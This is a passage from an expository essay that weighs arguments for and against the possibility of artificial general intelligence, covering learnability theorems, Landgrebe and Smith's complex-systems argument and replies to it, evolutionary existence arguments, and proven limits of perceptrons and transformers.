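In their simplest form, the no-free-lunch theorems state that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. This is compatible with a learner succeeding on photographs, even though no learner succeeds on everything.

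Three-bit inputs are enough to show this. There are eight of them, from 000 to 111, and each can have the label 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose that a learner has seen five labels:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |

The labels of 011, 110 and 111 are still unknown. Eight functions fit the five examples, one for each way of filling in the three missing labels. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these functions agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average is

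(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

Most people would notice that the label has so far matched the first bit and predict 0, 1 and 1. Someone who predicted the opposite would do just as well on average over the eight functions.

A related theorem concerns the worst case instead of the average. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove that no learning algorithm always works if it sees no more than half of the possible inputs. For every such algorithm, there is a distribution on which it has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate above 1/8, even though some function makes no errors on it.

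The result changes when the data has structure. If the label always copies one of the three bits, reverses one of them, or stays constant, only eight of the 256 functions are possible. Of these, only the function that copies the first bit fits the table, so the learner can predict the three missing labels with certainty.

The advantage increases with the length of the input. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit inputs but only 2,002 functions of this simple kind. Any two of these functions disagree on at least half of the inputs, so 20 random examples are enough to identify the right one with at least 99.8% probability. A learner that assumes the function is of this kind has an inductive bias. It does very well if the assumption is true, but may do no better than chance otherwise.

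Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used a convolutional network, whose bias suits photographs. It applies the same small detectors everywhere in an image, so once it learns to recognise an edge in one corner, it can recognise edges elsewhere. The network would have no advantage if the pixels were shuffled at random.

The no-free-lunch theorems and the Ingenia Theorem describe different obstacles. In the three-bit example, the learner lacks information, because eight functions fit the data and nothing favours one over another. The Ingenia Theorem applies even when the data contain enough information to identify a good program, because finding that program can take too long. A preference for short programs, as in Solomonoff induction, would address the lack of information, but the search could still take too long. A useful inductive bias must also make the search manageable. The assumption about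 single bits does this, since a computer can check 2,002 functions almost instantly.

Hirahara, with Nanashima, has also characterised, without any unproven assumption, the sources of sequences for which an efficient learning algorithm exists. Their criterion is a form of compression, in which a program predicts each symbol from the earlier ones and so needs less space to record it. They also construct an efficient algorithm that performs as well as any other efficient algorithm. Applying a result like this to human behaviour would require knowing how compressible human behaviour is, and a theorem about all sources can't settle that question about people.

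According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch publication on language and literature, van Rooij gave a talk presenting a version of the theorem in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification makes the theorem easier to defend, but machine learning researchers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

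### Repairing the proof

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he thinks someone could conceivably prove that it isn't. But he sees several barriers to such a proof. It would need an exact definition of "human-like", because nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to a distribution that has no mathematical description. One might try to show that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for a theorem about arbitrary distributions to nearly apply, but the evidence suggests that it isn't.

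A more promising approach would be to prove that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and a patient person can encrypt a message by hand. If some human behaviour is as unpredictable as a secure cipher, no feasible learner can imitate all of it. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the algorithm may become much easier to learn.

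Leaving those steps out could make the problem unlearnable, but also artificial. Guerzhoy's extreme case is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers. Nobody can predict the encrypted messages without the pad, and we wouldn't call a machine less intelligent for failing to do so. Guerzhoy also suspects that most of the complicated algorithms people carry out already exist as computer code. A learner that finds the code in its training data doesn't have to work out the algorithm from inputs and outputs. A successful repair of the proof would therefore have to identify behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters for general intelligence.

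The remaining barrier to a proof is inductive bias. A proof would have to show that every feasible learner fails, including one whose assumptions happen to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right assumptions, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

Children are an especially hard case for the claimed proof. If human thought is computation, as the authors accept, then a child's brain is a physical learner that comes to behave like a person after some years of experience. It starts with the biases evolution gave it, and it can ask questions and try things out as well as passively receive examples. A theorem that ruled out every feasible learner would therefore rule out the child too. A sceptic may reasonably answer that nobody knows how to give a machine the same start, but that is a gap in current knowledge rather than a proof of impossibility.

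### The burden of proof

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who claims the search for human-like AI is bound to succeed must show that a tractable procedure for it exists and that they have it. They say the Ingenia Theorem makes this impossible.

The challenge is fair if "inevitable" means certain, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But it is too demanding as a response to someone who only thinks AGI is likely. Engineers often have good evidence, but no guarantee, that a method will work, and the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that it will fail. For example, the team that found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities had no proof beforehand that their program would finish in a reasonable time.

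The authors also conclude that every AI system people produce in practice "necessarily" fails to meet even the theorem's low standard. They reason that feasible methods can't solve an intractable problem. But a method that fails to solve AI-by-Learning in general can still succeed on many particular sources, just as a program can solve particular travelling salesman problems. They also suggest that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If one accepts this, no test result could count against their view. Ruling out contrary evidence in this way would be reasonable only if the theorem covered human behaviour.

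They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. Even if engineers could make good models of each ability, they say, combining them would have to be intractable, because otherwise the engineers would have a tractable way to model all of cognition. This reasoning is valid if modelling all of cognition is intractable, so it depends on the same missing step as the main argument.

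The authors don't seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, two of them, van Rooij and Guest, repeat the view that AI systems are decoys that can't approximate human cognition. The paper is mainly about psychology, which they think has weak theoretical foundations and has paid too little attention to computational and formal skills. They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or using them as participants in experiments.

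Radboud University, where van Rooij works, quotes a comparison between AI models and tide tables. People made tables that predicted the tides long before they knew what caused them, and the tables don't explain the tides. The comparison is a good argument against treating a successful model as an explanation of the mind. But it doesn't support the claim that AI systems can't approximate human behaviour, since tide tables do approximate the tides well, which is why they are useful. Someone could accept everything van Rooij and Guest say about explanation and still expect engineers to build AGI.

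### What the theorem establishes

If the proof in the appendix is correct, under standard assumptions no feasible method can learn from every efficiently generated source of examples. This would be true even when a short, perfect program exists and the method only has to find a program of the permitted size that does slightly better than chance. The result would apply to all future learning methods as well as neural networks, and faster computers would not change it.

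The theorem therefore refutes the simple argument that machine learning will produce AGI because the brain computes some function, neural networks can represent any such function, and enough training will find it. The last step doesn't follow, because a network may be able to represent a function that no feasible training process can find. An optimist needs evidence that human behaviour is one of the learnable cases, and it has to come from facts about people and from the performance of trained systems.

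The theorem also assumes that examples are Ingenia's only source of information about D. The authors say Ingenia may use any method to produce the AI, but an engineer who studied the brain, or wrote known rules of language or logic into the program, would have information that the formal problem doesn't include. Such information can make an otherwise hopeless learning problem easy, as the key does for a cipher.

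## Complex systems, brains and whether intelligence can be modelled

Van Rooij and her co-authors accept that a program could behave like a person, but argue that nobody can find one by learning from examples. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the trouble lies in the mathematics such a program would need. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI, by which they mean an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument against its critics. In outline it is this:

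1. A complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, produces human intelligence.
2. Mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems.
3. A program can only carry out a mathematical model.
4. So no program can have general intelligence.

A computer chip is complicated, with billions of parts, but the authors call it a logic system rather than a complex one because its designers know the rules it follows. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features of a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. All four fundamental forces of physics act in it together. It has a steady supply of energy, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context, it is chaotic (small differences at the start can become large ones later), and it is non-ergodic, a term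 explained below.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because no premise says that an intelligent program has to be a model of the human organism. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds the missing premise in the book, where the authors write that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Simon describes a second way to complete the argument, in which an intelligent agent has to cope with complex systems around it, such as the weather and the stock market, and would need adequate models of them.

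### A gamble with two averages

A process is ergodic for some quantity if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means that

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the time average along a single run, and the right side is the ensemble average over all possible runs. Rolls of a fair die are ergodic because one die rolled a million times and a million dice each rolled once both average about 3.5.

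Suppose someone picks either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin at random and then tosses it forever. Averaged across all possible runs, half the tosses are heads, but any single run is all heads or all tails. The formal definition of ergodicity excludes this kind of split. A system is ergodic if its possible states can't be divided into separate regions, each with a positive probability, that the system never leaves once inside.

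Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the ensemble average grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original wealth. The growth factor per round is then

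√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%.

If a player starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead by then, and the average is high because a few of them have won huge amounts.

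### From the gamble to machine learning

Supervised learning, which Landgrebe and Smith say underlies all large language models, chooses a program f that makes few errors on n training examples. It minimises

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss measures how far the program's answer to xᵢ is from the correct answer yᵢ. A low R̂ is good evidence of future success if the future cases come from the same distribution, D₀, as the training examples. The authors argue that when the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the program will meet cases from a different distribution, D₁, and even a tiny training error then guarantees nothing. They consider human intelligence and its environment non-ergodic, so they conclude that nobody can ever sample human behaviour adequately.

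But non-ergodicity is different from a change of distribution. The process with the two trick coins is non-ergodic, yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the others in that run. The gamble is also non-ergodic, and its rule never changes. A program that predicts wealth in dollars will have to handle amounts in round 100 that were not in its training data, whereas a program that predicts the growth factor will deal with the same two values in every round. Whether the distribution shifts therefore depends on the quantity the learner tracks, and that is a matter of inductive bias.

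Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. If so, those systems are hard to learn because they lack such patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that human behaviour has too few. Human behaviour clearly has some, since they accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a program will fail. The authors predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph typed into a chatbot is a new sequence, and chatbots often answer sensibly. The authors may mean a deeper kind of novelty, but then they need to say which kind. They discount high benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data, though they also say that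 flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

### Learning from the past

If a non-ergodic environment made past data useless, people couldn't learn from experience either. A doctor usually does well even though her patients differ from those she trained on, the world has changed since she qualified, and nobody can guarantee that her training still applies.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people prepare a great deal. The doctor studied for years, and evolution shaped her brain for hundreds of millions of years before that. People do handle situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met, but Landgrebe and Smith don't explain how. They describe their view as a strict form of materialism, so they must hold that some physical process in the brain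 does it. Since that process succeeds despite non-ergodicity, non-ergodicity alone can't make success impossible for a machine.

They could say that people keep adapting while a trained model stays fixed, but that objection would apply to fixed models, not to machines in general.

Simon makes a similar point about coping. People don't cope especially well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and imperfect computer models are arguably their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If such models are good enough for coping, a machine doesn't need better ones. If they aren't, people don't cope either, so coping can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence.

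### The existence argument

The simplest reason to think AGI is possible is that people already have general intelligence. If people are physical systems, then physical processes can produce it. Showing that a computer could have it too requires a further premise about what computers can simulate.

The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. It doesn't cover brains, storms and other things that don't follow written instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about physics, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It says that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a universal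 quantum computer that could.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument in three steps:

1. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and forces in the system and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any precision.

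Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. One is that the principle is a conjecture, which is true. Penrose, for instance, has to reject it, because he thinks brains use physics that no computer can simulate. But Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once those dynamics are known.

Their second objection is that nobody will ever know enough to simulate a particular brain this way, which would require its Hamiltonian, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and a description of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't refute the existence argument, which uses the principle only to show that a suitable program exists. It also changes their claim. If a suitable program may exist and the difficulty is in obtaining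 it, then AGI is not impossible in the way that solving the halting problem is. The claim is closer to unlearnability, except that it covers every way of obtaining the program, not only learning.

It is also questionable whether a model of intelligence needs this level of detail. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which someone flying a hot-air balloon doesn't need to apply the laws of mechanics to each atom of gas, and the extra information would only get in the way. Nobody has shown that intelligence depends on the exact state of every particle in the brain.

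The third objection is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and wouldn't predict the open environment around it. But a person is also just one trajectory, and can't predict the environment either. Simon illustrates the mistake with hurricanes. Perhaps nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will make landfall, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Someone who wants to upload her own mind may need a copy of one particular system, but an engineer who wants AGI only needs another system of the same type, meaning one with human-level intelligence, whether or not it is as complex as a human.

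### What neural networks can represent

Another argument for AGI is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough neural network can represent it. It relies on universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989.

A network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

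The matrix A and the vector b combine the inputs into k hidden units, a fixed curve σ transforms the value of each unit, and C combines the results into the output. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs K, and let ε be any positive error, however small. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for some number of units k and some choice of A, b and C,

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

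An S-shaped σ shows why this works for a single input. A steep S-curve is nearly a step, and subtracting a second step that starts a little further along leaves a bump. To approximate the temperature over a day, one can place a bump of the right height at each hour, or at each minute for more accuracy. A polynomial σ doesn't work because adding units can't raise the degree. For example, a sum of polynomials of degree 3 never has a degree higher than 3.

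The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be small. If a task has 100 inputs, dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to place a bump on each one. A useful network has to exploit some structure in the function.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that representational capacity isn't the limiting factor, but they correctly point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether training on finite data will find the right A, b and C. The Ingenia Theorem exposes the same gap. They also object that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded sets of inputs, whereas natural systems have open, shifting domains. They add that a non-ergodic process may not have a stable function to approximate.

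These other objections are weaker. A person's senses deliver a limited range of signals for a limited number of years, so the inputs are bounded. Changing behaviour can still come from a fixed function if the input includes enough of the context. The right answer to "What day is it?" is different every day, but "read the date from the calendar" is one rule. Similarly, a person's reactions at 20 and at 60 could both come from one function of everything that has happened to her so far, perhaps with some randomness. That input would be enormous, which makes the function harder to learn.

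### Matching people without modelling them

The book's central argument is that no machine can match the human mind's performance because nobody can fully model the mind. Rapaport disputes both the premise and the inference.

Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot" in the premise. The epistemic one is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the logical one is that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version and compare their result to the halting problem, but they don't give a proof of that kind. According to Rapaport, they write that the discovery of such a method would have to be even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite leading physicists who thought it would never come. He replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that their evidence about the limits of "any known type" of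 model supports only the epistemic version. He is right, because expert pessimism is some evidence that a discovery is unlikely but doesn't show that it is mathematically impossible.

Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method, and emulates it if it also works the same way inside. AGI requires only simulation, and the simulation can be loose, since people differ widely and a machine only has to fall somewhere in the human range.

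Rapaport also objects that the authors demand perfection. They want self-driving cars, for example, to have the sort of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have it, and he thinks the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents. Their examples of failed conversation include answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question and missing a pun, but people sometimes do both.

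The charge of perfectionism isn't entirely fair, because Simon reports that they count a model as adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task. But this reading leaves them with more to prove, because they would have to show that every possible model is less accurate than people are across the range of tasks people manage. General facts about complex systems aren't enough to show this.

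Rapaport quotes the claim that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this to suggest that complete models are in NP, but it is more naturally a point about chaos, in which errors grow exponentially but running times need not. Suppose an error of one millionth doubles every second. After 20 seconds it is larger than 1, so a long forecast is worthless. But if an agent looks again every five seconds and corrects the error back to one millionth, it never exceeds 32 millionths. Drivers also correct their course as they go, so they don't need to predict the whole journey before setting off.

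The third premise of the argument, that a program can only carry out a mathematical model, also has two meanings. In the weak sense, every program carries out a mathematical model of something, because it follows exact rules. The argument depends on the strong sense, in which an intelligent program must carry out a model *of the human mind*. Deep Blue followed exact rules and beat Garry Kasparov, though nobody had a model of Kasparov's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this example because chess is a narrow task. They think general intelligence is different because it requires the whole system to work, since intoxication and neurological or psychiatric illness impair people's behaviour even when they disturb only part of the brain. This shows how much a human brain depends on its parts, but not that another design would need the same ones.

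They could fall back on the claim that an intelligent machine must itself be a complex system, whether or not it models one. Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system couldn't be one. He points to the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules on a grid produce elaborate moving patterns, and to neural networks during training. Training can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, which makes it non-ergodic, and small changes at the start can alter the outcome. It is debatable whether these systems have all seven features in the intended sense, because Simon counts features such as energy supply and overlapping forces *within* the simulation. But these systems show that engineers can build things whose behaviour they can't predict in detail.

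### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of anything. A second version of the existence argument holds that if a blind process produced intelligence, clever engineers probably can too, so it concerns difficulty as well as possibility. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this argument, which Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had defended. Moravec compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it.

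Shulman and Bostrom give the premises as follows, with AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

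A variant replaces the engineers' ingenuity with brute force, by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, erring on the high side, that animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them at any time. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. (The figures they list for single neurons put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10¹⁶, and a machine a million times as fast would still be a billion times too slow for their lowest figure. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the arms races between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows how much computation this would save.

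Both versions depend on the second premise, which has a less obvious problem, an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone asking how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had. Our existence therefore shows that evolution *can* produce intelligence, but perhaps not that it does so easily.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so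 the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This multiplies the odds of tails by 100, which cancels the evidence from the room number and makes the odds even.

The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm any contrary evidence. It also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, so we have to choose between them on other evidence.

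Some of that evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent, since the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use, as did crows, so these abilities are probably not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. But the ancestor already had a nervous system, and evolving one might have taken extraordinary luck.

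Timing provides more evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps" in order, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which the Earth is habitable. The probability of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, then among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the fraction where it appears as early as it did here is

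(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

For seven hard steps this is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from the economist Robin Hanson. For 100 steps it is about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and very likely no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not how improbable each one can be. The physicist Brandon Carter even argued that our late arrival suggests that intelligence is rare, because if it typically evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared much earlier.

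Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. It does not affect the simpler existence argument, since the existence of intelligence would prove that matter can think even if it arose by a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

The dilemma mentioned earlier combines the existence argument with complexity theory. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy grants that a sceptic can believe in the unlikely event without contradiction, perhaps by appealing to a selection effect, but he thinks doubting that P differs from NP is clearly the better choice.

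The choice is less clear than he suggests. With enough planets, an event that is extremely unlikely on any one of them will probably happen on some, and those are the only planets where anyone will wonder about it. This requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, but some cosmologists take that possibility seriously. If P = NP, a fast algorithm exists, but that wouldn't explain what happened unless mutation and selection had acted as one.

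The dilemma also leaves out some possibilities. One, already mentioned, is that the problem is hard in the worst case but the instance nature faced was manageable. Another is that the instance was small enough for an exponential search to finish. Under Shulman and Bostrom's simplest neuron model, animal brains have performed about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations in a billion years. If checking each candidate took one operation, that would be enough to try every combination of 147 yes-or-no choices, without relying on luck and whether or not P = NP. This possibility gives the sceptic some support. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second could cover only 84 such choices in a year, so engineers would need a shortcut that evolution didn't have.

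The natural processes that produced intelligence might also have involved quantum effects that ordinary computers can't imitate efficiently. Most experts doubt that even quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems quickly, and if some natural process does solve them quickly, engineers could try to build machines that use it.

The dilemma is therefore a good reply only to the claim that every route to human-level language, including the natural one, is intractable. Landgrebe and Smith instead claim that people can't obtain the right model, however fast their computers are, and P = NP wouldn't change their conclusion.

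## Proven limits of particular architectures

Universal approximation theorems apply to networks that can have as many units as the task needs. Real designs fix some dimensions in advance, and researchers have proved for several designs that no setting of the parameters can do a particular task.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The oldest example is Minsky and Papert's result about single-layer perceptrons. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a perceptron multiplies each by a weight and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or should give 1 when exactly one input is 1. The weights would therefore have to satisfy four inequalities:

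- 0 ≤ θ, for inputs 0 and 0
- w₁ > θ, for inputs 1 and 0
- w₂ > θ, for inputs 0 and 1
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, for inputs 1 and 1

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy every line, so more data or better training can't help.

A second layer solves the problem. Two hidden units each add up the inputs. The first outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5, which means at least one input is 1, and the second outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5. For inputs 1 and 1 the difference is 0, and for inputs 1 and 0 it is 1, as required.

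With the extra layer, the network could represent the function, but the perceptron's learning rule adjusted only one layer of weights. Researchers needed another method to train the hidden units, and backpropagation became the standard one in the 1980s. Guerzhoy notes that one can also read Minsky and Papert as claiming more broadly that even perceptrons with several layers can't represent more complex functions at a practical size. That would be an intractability argument, and the four inequalities don't support it.

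### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions, a process called attention, and then transforms that information. All positions can do this at the same time. A longer text requires more work within each layer but no more layers, so the number of steps that must happen in sequence is the same for ten words as for ten thousand.

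Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that, under their assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. A threshold gate checks whether at least k, or at most k, of its inputs are 1, much like a perceptron with equal weights.

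TC⁰ includes a generalised exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. The first layer has n gates, and gate k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1. If exactly three inputs are 1, gates 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the rest output 0. Alternately adding and subtracting the outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The total is always 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number, and a couple more layers can check which it is.

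One problem that seems to need many steps in sequence is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone swaps pairs of cups. The input is the list of swaps. A machine with five internal states can follow the ball by updating its state after each swap, but most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain this problem. If they are right, no single transformer can immediately give the correct final position for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal derive similar limits for solving systems of linear equations, satisfiability and the kind of planning that Bylander analysed.

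These limits rest on conjectures, as most claims of intractability do, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, or even than NP. They concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer might still solve every case short enough to arise in practice. The proof also assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the transformer is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and real models use 16 or 32 bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine assumed infinite precision.

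The most important condition of Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem for chatbots is that the transformer does not use its own output as input. They state that the theorem does not cover models that do, and chatbots do this with every token.

### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought is a series of tokens that a model produces before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so every token adds a round of sequential computation. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It then needs only the last position and the next swap to work out the new position.

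*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much reasoning before answering can help. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A threshold circuit can count easily, so the theorem did not make V3's failure inevitable. One difficulty was that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", and spelling it out separates the letters.

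Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps, for an input of length n:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cup problem |
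| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, using one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To continue, the transformer needs the symbol on the current square of the tape, so it must find the last token that records a write there. The current square's position is the sum of the moves so far, but attention computes averages, so square 3 shows up as 3/10 at step 10 and as 3/20 at step 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) and rescaling each to a standard length. Both pairs become the same vector, so the transformer can match them.

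This construction uses idealised attention, which gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and slightly non-standard versions of two other components. The precision must also grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that chain of thought lets transformers with finite precision and a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential problems. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unbounded.

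Like the universal approximation theorems, these proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times may take too much computation to be practical. Even so, the limit on a single pass is no longer a reason to think transformers can't do what other computers can.

### A budget for each token

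Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, nevertheless argue that such a limit makes language models unfit for complex tasks, including many that companies want to give to AI agents. They estimate that a model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A small Llama model that they measured performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. Their argument is roughly this:

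1. A model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. So the model will get such tasks wrong, or right only by accident.

The second premise is true. It follows from the time hierarchy theorem, in which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that a computer can solve more problems with more time. But the first premise covers the computation in only one pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is the task of listing all 2ᵏ strings of k tokens from a vocabulary of two. A model makes at least one pass for each string, so its total computation grows with the list. A computer's processor also does a bounded amount of work in each clock cycle, and does long calculations by using many cycles.

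Some of their examples fit within even a single pass's budget. Their theorem covers tasks of "complexity O(n³) or higher", such as multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way. The prompt must contain both matrices, or 2n² numbers, so the single-pass budget of N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

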